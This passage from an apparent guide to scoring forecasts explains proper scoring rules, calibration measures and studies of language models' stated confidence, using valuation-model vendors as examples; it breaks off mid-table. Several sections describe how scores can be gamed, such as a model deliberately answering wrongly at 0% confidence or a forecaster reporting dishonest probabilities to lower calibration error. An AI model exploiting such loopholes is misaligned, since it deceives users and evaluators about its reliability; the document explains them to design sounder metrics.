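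There are infinitely many proper rules, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general recipe for them. For a yes-or-no event, the tester chooses any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards everywhere. When a forecaster reports p, the tester draws the tangent to the curve at p. The forecaster's score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, their expected score is therefore the tangent's height at q. Since the curve bends upwards, every tangent lies below it except at the point where they touch, so the forecaster's expected score is highest when they report q. The curve −q(1 − q) produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) does the same for the logarithmic score.

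Gneiting and Raftery also tested the effect of using an improper rule. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar; the typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread among them. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors to find which scored best. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under the linear score, an improper rule that scores a forecast by the probability density it puts on the observed value, the best factor was 0.05. A weather service that tuned its forecasts to this score would have made them twenty times more overconfident.

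### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.20 doesn't reveal whether a vendor is badly calibrated, poor at telling cases apart, or working on difficult houses. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His decomposition groups together all the cases that received the same stated probability:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

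- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)²
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of cases in group k, p_k is the probability stated for them, o_k is how often the event happened in that group, and ō is how often it happened overall. Despite its name, the reliability term is an error, so a lower value is better. For vendor B the calculation is:

| Stated probability | Houses | Observed frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
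|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011 | 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.020 |
| 85% | 3 | 67% | 0.3 × 0.18² = 0.010 | 0.3 × 0.07² = 0.001 |
| 40% | 2 | 0% | 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.032 | 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.072 |
| All | 10 | 60% | 0.053 | 0.093 |

The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and B's Brier score is 0.053 − 0.093 + 0.24 = 0.20. Vendor A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.24.

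Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms more intuitively. If a tester replaces B's 95%, 85% and 40% with the observed frequencies of 80%, 67% and 0%, the score improves from 0.200 to 0.147. This improvement of 0.053 is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.147 and 0.24, the score for always giving the overall frequency.

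This matters to a buyer because, as Zhu and Ebert explain in a note on forecast verification, a statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution. A lender could improve B's scores by relabelling them, but relabelling A's scores would not make them informative, because they are all identical. Ten houses are far too few to set the new labels, and the corrected score of 0.147 is too favourable to B because the same houses were used to set the labels and to test them.

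The decomposition can mislead when groups are small. If a vendor gives every house a slightly different probability, such as 61.3% or 61.4%, each house forms its own group, and the observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum even if the decimals are random. Testers avoid this by putting similar probabilities into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. With ten bins, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for language models' verbalized confidence. This discrepancy is small, but many of the differences between vendors are also small.

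Readers can also easily mistake one term of the Brier score for the whole score. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the Brier score as the area between the reliability curve and the diagonal, but that area measures only reliability. By that measure, vendor A would have a perfect score because its single point lies on the diagonal.

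### Comparing scores from different test sets

The uncertainty term depends on how often the event happens and, as Zhu and Ebert put it, "has nothing to do with forecast quality". Suppose a vendor tests its AVM in a suburb of similar houses, where 95% of its estimates fall within 10% of the sale price. If it gives every house a score of 95%, its Brier score is 0.0475, far better than vendor B's 0.20. But because every house gets the same score, customers can't use the scores to tell which estimates are more likely to be off, as they can with B's.

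Differences between populations can affect Brier scores more than differences between vendors. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) calculates that a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07 when the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, whereas misjudging a risk by ten percentage points worsens it by only 0.01. In Hoessly's simulations of medical predictions, forecasts that were ten points too high in an easy population scored better (0.064) than perfect forecasts in a harder one (0.168).

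Two vendors' scores aren't fully comparable, even on the same cases, if each vendor states the probability that its own output is right. The uncertainty term in the score depends on how often a model is right, so it differs between a more accurate language model and a weaker one on the same questions. For this reason, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares the term only within one model and one dataset.

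Skill scores are the usual remedy for differences in how often the event happens. They compare a forecaster with a simple reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. With the observed frequency as the reference, the suburban vendor has a skill of 0 and vendor B has a skill of 1 − 0.20/0.24 = 0.17. This ranks vendor B higher, which is a more sensible order.

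But a skill score corrects only for what the reference captures. Suppose that in each of two sets of houses, half the estimates fall within 10%. In the first set, each estimate has either a 95% or a 5% chance of doing so, and a forecaster with good data can tell which. In the second, every estimate has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster would have a skill of 0.81 on the first set and 0 on the second.

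Mixing different kinds of cases can also create apparent skill. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of suburban houses, with a 95% hit rate, and rural houses, with a 55% hit rate. A vendor that states 95% for every suburban house and 55% for every rural one has no skill within either group, but its skill against the combined frequency of 75% is 0.21. Knowing that rural houses are harder to value is useful, but it doesn't help a lender that works only in rural areas.

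A skill score also depends on the choice of reference. Siegert scored seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures against two references. The figures imply a skill of about 36% against the historical record, but only 23% against a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. The historical record was too easy to beat because summers were getting warmer.

Finally, turning a proper score into a skill score can make it improper if the tester takes the reference frequency from the test cases, since the outcomes then affect the denominator as well as the numerator. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing that the benefit of a dishonest report fades as the number of cases grows. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the reference frequency from earlier data, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note. Even then, skill scores are unstable when there are few cases, and CAWCR warns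 that this is especially true when the event is rare.

### Scoring a range or a whole distribution

Many AVMs report a price range, and checking only how often the price falls inside it isn't enough. A vendor could give an absurdly wide range for nine houses in ten and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth, and its 90% ranges would contain about 90% of the prices. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the price x with probability 1 − α, with α/2 left over on each side, it is:

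Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range)

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each dollar by which the outcome falls outside the range adds as much to the score as twenty dollars of width. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95% ranges for a simulated series of numbers. With each method, the ranges contained very close to 95% of the outcomes. The method with the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79 in width, had an interval score of 10.64. Ranges taken from the true distribution were slightly wider, averaging 4.00, but had a better score of 9.55. The narrowest method had a lower average width because its range shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

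If a vendor reports a full distribution of possible prices, a tester can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It takes the event "the price is at most y", calculates the squared error of the vendor's probability for that event, and adds up the results over every possible y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy

Here F(y) is the stated probability that the price is at most y, and H(y) is 1 if the actual price is at most y and 0 otherwise. For a normal distribution with spread s around the estimate, the integral becomes:

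CRPS = s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

In this formula, z is the error divided by s, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

For example, vendors C and D both value a house at $400,000, but C states a spread of $40,000 and D a spread of $20,000. Lower scores in the table are better.

| | Vendor C | Vendor D |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | $334,000 to $466,000 | $367,000 to $433,000 |
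| Interval score if the house sells for $405,000 | $132,000 | $66,000 |
| Interval score if it sells for $440,000 | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| CRPS if it sells for $405,000 | $9,600 | $5,200 |
| CRPS if it sells for $440,000 | $24,100 | $29,100 |

Vendor D's confidence improves its score when the price is close to the estimate and worsens it otherwise. For a vendor that reports only a price estimate, the CRPS equals the absolute error, which would be $5,000 or $40,000 here. A lender can therefore use the CRPS to compare vendors that state their uncertainty with vendors that don't.

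The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it depends only on the probability density at the exact outcome. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which this encouraged entrants to put artificial spikes of density on the particular values the outcome could take. Forecasters could do the same with house prices because so many of them are round numbers. A spike only a few dollars wide barely changes the CRPS.

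### The trap in scoring confidence in one's own answer

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes a fixed event. But when a language model answers a question and states its confidence, the event is "this answer is right", so the model can choose which event it is scored on by choosing its answer.

If a calibrated model gives an answer with probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and worst at 50%. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that correctly rules out two options, guesses between the others and states 50% has a worse expected score, 0.25, even though its answer is more likely to be right. A model can also get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%.

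ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this score in *ConfidenceBench*, with 0.1875 as the baseline for random guessing, so a score somewhat above the baseline doesn't by itself show poor calibration. An expected score above 0.25 does, because no calibrated model can do that badly. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting real events, scores multiple-choice questions in the same way because it records only the chosen option and its confidence.

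One fix is to ask for a probability for every option and add up the squared errors, as Brier originally did. The blind guesser puts 25% on each option and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The model that has ruled out two options puts 50% on each of the others and scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is now better. A model can't improve its score by picking a wrong answer, because the score covers the same four options whichever one it picks.

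*FutureSim* (2026) extends the idea to questions without a fixed list of answers by letting a model name several outcomes and give each a probability. In one example, the model forecasts which team will win the 2026 Super Bowl. A forecast that gives 15% to the Seattle Seahawks, who won, and 55% to the Kansas City Chiefs gets a negative score, while a forecast that names no team gets zero. However, a model can't list every possible answer to a question that calls for a long calculation or a paragraph of text.

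The other repair needs only one answer and one confidence. It subtracts the squared error from a point for correctness:

Combined score = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and higher scores are better. The extra y doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest reporting still gives the highest expected score for any given answer. That expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer it thinks most likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves both properties and uses the score to train language models.

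| What the model does | Stated confidence | Own-answer Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score over all options (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Rules out two options, then guesses | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Knows the answer and gives it | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the answer but gives a wrong one | 0% | 0 | Not possible | 0 |

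*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from a model in which each user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least some threshold t. The user gains 1 − t if an accepted answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average user's gain is half the combined score. The score therefore measures how useful the answer and its confidence are, taken together, to users with different thresholds.

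The score's incentives depend on the balance between its two parts. If the squared error counts double, a blind guess at 25% confidence has an expected score of −0.125, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% is again the better choice. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score fails for the same reason, as Damani and colleagues point out. An honest answer at 50% then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberate mistake scores zero. Even the standard version gives little incentive to improve a hopeless answer, since raising its chance of being correct to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected score. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains models that use tools such as web search, strengthens this incentive by giving the squared error a weight of one third.

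House valuations have the same problem, because the event "the sale price is within 10% of this estimate" depends on the vendor's own estimate. Suppose one AVM is within 10% for 55% of houses and gives every estimate a confidence of 55%, while another is within 10% for 20% of them and gives every estimate a confidence of 20%. Their Brier scores are 0.2475 and 0.16, so the much less accurate AVM gets the better (lower) score. A vendor that doubled all its estimates and gave each a confidence of 0% would do better still. A skill score doesn't help, because the first two AVMs' confidences equal their own hit rates, so both have a skill of zero.

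The better AVM wins under the combined score, 0.30 to 0.04. However, this score rewards a vendor for choosing the estimate most likely to have the price within 10% of it. If the distribution of possible prices is skewed, that estimate may differ from the median price, which some lenders would prefer. A tester can avoid this by asking for a full distribution and using the CRPS, which scores every vendor on the same events, such as "the price is at most $400,000". This is the counterpart of scoring all four options, but it requires more than the single percentage used by the Common Confidence Score.

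### Why expected calibration error is not proper

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives vendors a reason to report less than they know. Suppose a vendor knows the exact chance for each of 1,000 houses, and these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If it reports them truthfully, the observed frequency in each of ten bins will differ from the stated one through random variation, and its ECE will be about 0.03. If it says 50% for every house, all the houses fall into one bin, the random variation averages out more, and its ECE will be about 0.01. The Brier score correctly ranks the truthful report as better, at about 0.17 compared with 0.25 for the constant 50%.

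More bins make the problem worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers the extreme case in which an honest forecaster's stated probabilities are all different, so each forms its own bin. If the true chances lie between one third and two thirds, this forecaster has an ECE of at least one third, while one who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero.

A forecaster that learns outcomes along the way can cheat more directly, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose it honestly gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin flips, and 56 come up heads. It can then say 50% for twelve later events that it knows won't happen. Now 56 of its 112 forecasts at 50% have come true, which is exactly half. Under the Brier score, each of those twelve dishonest forecasts would have added a penalty of 0.25.

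Some calibration measures avoid this flaw. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary, square the difference between the total stated probability and the number of events in each bin, and average over all boundaries. An honest forecaster has the lowest expected error on this measure. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, adapted the approach to problems with many possible answers. When they compared image classifiers using 5 bins and 2,000 bins, the standard calibration error gave opposite rankings, while their measures gave much more stable ones.

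ECE is still useful for diagnosis, because a proper score can hide miscalibration that matters to a user. If a vendor exaggerates every probability by ten points, its Brier score worsens by only 0.01, which a slightly easier set of houses could offset. Its ECE would be about 0.10, in the same units as the probabilities a lender reads. A tester can therefore rank vendors with a proper score, then use ECE with a reliability diagram to check whether their probabilities need correcting. The tester should report the number of cases and bins with any ECE, since a value of 0.03 on 1,000 houses may be due to chance.

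## Confidence stated by language models

A vendor of automated valuation models (AVMs) can base its confidence score on a record of past errors. A language model's stated percentage usually has no such record behind it, because the model writes it as ordinary text. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These three methods can produce very different numbers for the same answer.

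### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how, after the word "Confidence:", the model has some probability of writing each number from 0 to 100. Suppose 95 has a probability of 60%, 90 has 30% and 50 has 10%. The user will most likely see "95", but nothing in this step checks how often the model is right when it writes 95.

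The single number a model states leaves out the probabilities of the other numbers it could have stated. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one standard dataset and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer scale. In the example above, the weighted confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 89. In the paper's tests, this was the best method for deciding which answers to discard, and it needed no extra runs of the model.

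Token probability skips the stated number and looks at the answer itself. If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

Probability of the answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Multiplying token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gives an answer a score of 0.68. Longer answers tend to score lower, so researchers often take the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens. Here it is 0.88. Neither figure is the chance that the answer is right. For example, a model that knows the answer may divide its probability between "New York" and "New York City", which lowers the score of each.

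Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the token C is bound to be very likely, even if the reasoning before it was poor.

Outsiders often can't get token probabilities. Michael and colleagues obtained them from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from two Llama models that they ran themselves, but not from OpenAI's o3. The probabilities from DeepSeek were unusable. Access can differ even between two models from the same vendor. A tester who wants the same signal from every vendor has to use stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers.

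To measure agreement, a tester asks the same question many times. If 15 of 20 replies give the same answer, the confidence is 75%. This takes twenty times as much compute as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* combines agreement with stated confidence. The model also rates some alternative answers, each in a separate request. If it gives 90% to its own answer but also 60% and 30% to two answers that contradict it, the three add up to 180%, and dividing by that total cuts the 90% to 50%. The full method, which also counts agreement, did better with 10 runs than agreement alone did with 100.

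Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge whether a proposed answer was true. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to put its confidence into words, and Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Tian's group found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, but later studies produced conflicting results on whether it is better calibrated than token probability.

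### What the prompt and the scale change

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect across 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. They used Tian's prompt to get an answer and a stated confidence from each model. They then kept the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after several different pieces of text.

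| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.57 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.55 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.72 |
| The prompt that asks for a guess and a probability | 0.76 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 throughout. A researcher using the bare question would conclude that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than the other method, while one using the full prompt would conclude the opposite. On average, switching between the two prompts changed the AUROC gap between the methods by 0.189, compared with a gap of only 0.145 with the bare question. For ECE, the change was 0.287 and the gap with the bare question was 0.304. On each measure, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear changes.

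The bare question may be an unfair baseline, because a chat model would normally begin with something like "The capital of Australia is" and so gives a low probability to a reply that starts with "Canberra". The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question, compared with 0.73 after the full prompt. When Kim and Kang instead used the instruction to give a short guess as the baseline, the changes shrank to 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and no switch was statistically clear. Much of the effect therefore comes from telling the model what kind of answer to write.

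Another test of stated confidence supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability. The models gave different probabilities to different spellings of the same correct answer. They barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they favoured their own wrong answers. All five models had only about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better. But the effect of the preceding text also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

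Kim and Kang turned their findings into a reporting checklist. The choices they varied were:

- the text before the answer and the place where the answer starts
- the way of combining token probabilities, such as the geometric mean or the first token alone
- the rule for grading answers, and whether the questions are multiple choice
- the method of estimating calibration error

They also always require both confidence scores and the grade to refer to the same answer. They found that measuring the probability of the answer in the key instead of the model's own answer, as some studies do, lowered the token score by 0.46 on average with the full prompt. The method of estimating calibration error mattered least, changing the gap by at most 0.027.

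The scale also affects stated confidence. Dai and Wang found that, on the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions, GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42%, and two Llama 4 models gave 90 most often.

They then tried other scales and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic from psychology called meta-d′:

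meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of right answers that received high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers that did, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones received high confidence, meta-d′ would be Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.3) = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36. The model's efficiency is meta-d′ divided by a similar measure of how well the model does the task. An efficiency of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers.

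Every model had higher efficiency on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d′. Part of that drop may come from the method, which counts confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the scale, so only a 5 qualifies on the scale from 0 to 5.

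Models also adapted poorly to unusual scales. When Dai and Wang set the range from 60 to 100, the responses stayed near the top. A 90 is only three quarters of the way up that scale, so a model that writes 90 regardless of the scale states less confidence there than on the usual one. A tester who changes the scale has to check that the model's numbers change with it.

### Tests across vendors

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of six models from six vendors, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which are newer than the models in most calibration studies. No comparable independent test of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families appears to have been published. The models answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. They searched the folder with software tools, then gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to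 100 and a list of supporting files. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files in the folder and three times with the full folder. In a separate quiz, five of the six models, plus one from xAI, read values from images of charts and tables.

| Task | Claude Fable 5: stated | Claude Fable 5: correct | GPT-5.6-sol: stated | GPT-5.6-sol: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
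| Charts and tables | 89% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 92% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Documents, full folder | 88% | 81% | 98% | 79% |

GPT-5.6-sol was well calibrated on the charts but overconfident by 16 to 19 points on the documents, because its confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell. Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts and overconfident by 8 points with the full folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol both stated 98% confidence on the same chart quiz, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 84% right, 13 points below GPT-5.6-sol.

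These results are rough. With 41 questions, chance alone could easily move measured accuracy by six points, and repeating the questions helps only a little. The grading software also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Some of the apparent overconfidence came from these grading errors. With the full folder, the six models gave a confidence of 80 or more to 72% of the answers graded wrong, but Sánchez found that this share fell to about half under a provisional regrading.

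In a larger study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven older models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. They registered their plan in advance. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the models to give a probability for every option. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

That average obscures a hard-easy effect, which psychologists had already found in people. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 59% right, but nearly all were underconfident on the science questions. A simple explanation is that stated confidence changes too little with difficulty. A model that states about 88% confidence on every question will be underconfident where it gets 95%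 right and overconfident where it gets 60% right. GPT-5.6-sol's results on charts and documents fit this pattern.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. It gives a model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables then supply the actual probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is:

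P = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. The tables give the true probability that each guess is correct, so a tester can compare the model's stated confidence with that probability directly, without needing hundreds of outcomes to average out luck.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. The five models marketed for reasoning did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

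| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was within the margin | 54% | 53% |
| Average stated confidence | 54% | 67% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The guesses were about equally good, so the difference is almost entirely in the confidence. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 in the last row, where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty perfectly and 1 means that it does not vary with difficulty. LifeEval is a narrow test, though, and models may have seen the life tables in training. A model that can recall the table can work out the right probability without being able to judge its own reliability.

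For *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each of 15 models 200 private questions three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. The difference between the volunteer and the two best models is well within the variation between runs, and one person's score under those conditions is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

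Five models did worse than the random baseline of 0.1875. The score covers only the answer each model chose, so this doesn't make them worse than a blind guesser. As checks, the table also gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy every time, and a combined score, which is accuracy minus the Brier score.

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | Combined score (higher is better) |
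|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.66 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.33 |
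| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.19 |

All five of the "worse than random" models do much better than a blind guesser on the combined score. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored better than they would have by always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence, so their confidence carried some information. Only Flash-Lite's stated confidence was clearly harmful, because a user would have done far better to ignore it and assume 55% every time. The combined score also breaks the tie at the top in favour of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got more answers right.

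Refusals affect these scores too. *ConfidenceBench* replaces a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875 on that question. This hurts a model that would have scored better than that on the questions it refused, but helps one that would have scored worse. GPT-5 Nano refused about 19% of the time, so refusals account for roughly a quarter of its Brier score of 0.133. Most refusals came on questions about a particular word in a well-known book, largely because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so scores on those questions partly reflect vendors' copyright policies.

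Results on real events are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on 300 prediction-market questions. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, but calibration error varied threefold. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 27% of the time on average. Extra reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score on *ConfidenceBench*, from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but it made GPT-5.2's calibration worse on the prediction-market questions. The reasoning models' advantage on LifeEval may therefore not carry over to questions that depend on facts a model can't work out by reasoning.

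Models can also predict whether they will succeed at a task before they start it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found every model they tested overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed. A user who asks for a model's confidence halfway through a long task may therefore get a less reliable number than at the start.

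*Humanity's Last Exam* provides a regular comparison between vendors. Scale AI, which helps run it, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence but ranks the models by accuracy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes overconfidence on the exam in its public dashboard's Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Because the questions are hard, the calibration error partly measures ability. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 60 points when it gets 30% right and 40 points when it gets 50% right, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

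### What training does to stated confidence

After a language model learns to predict text, the vendor trains it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This second stage, called post-training, tends to raise the model's confidence more than its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which showed that post-training damaged the model's calibration. They also checked nine more recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offered these nine as examples, not as a full survey.

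One cause of overconfidence is how vendors reward answers. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. People may also prefer confident replies, in which case training on their preferences rewards confidence directly. The chat format also contributes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

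A language model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three small open models. They asked each model each question 50 times to measure how often it was right, and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some quantity. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

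A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated combinations of activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Miao and Ungar conclude that a model can represent how likely it is to be right and still fail to use this when it states its confidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two probes can use different activations and still make similar predictions. The accuracy probe also learned from graded answers, which the model doesn't have when it states its confidence.

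In a more direct second experiment, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations raised or lowered its stated confidence almost in proportion to the pattern's strength. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, average confidence ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on the pattern's strength, compared with 45% without the pattern. Setting the strength according to the model's internal estimate of accuracy improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

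They also found that asking for an answer and a confidence rating together can worsen the alignment between the model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers of the network, so the drop at any single layer is smaller than the two figures suggest. Nearly all the cross-vendor tests above ask for the answer and the confidence rating together.

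Vendors can train a model on its own mistakes instead of adjusting its activations. ConfTuner does this with a version of the Brier score that covers every confidence the model might have written:

Tokenized Brier score = Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first example of this section, where the model might write 95, 90 or 50, a wrong answer would score 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.90² + 0.1 × 0.50² = 0.81. Training lowers the score by moving probability towards smaller numbers after wrong answers and towards larger numbers after right ones. Li and colleagues prove that the expected score is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

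They trained three small models on one dataset, HotpotQA, and tested them on that and four others.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on four other datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
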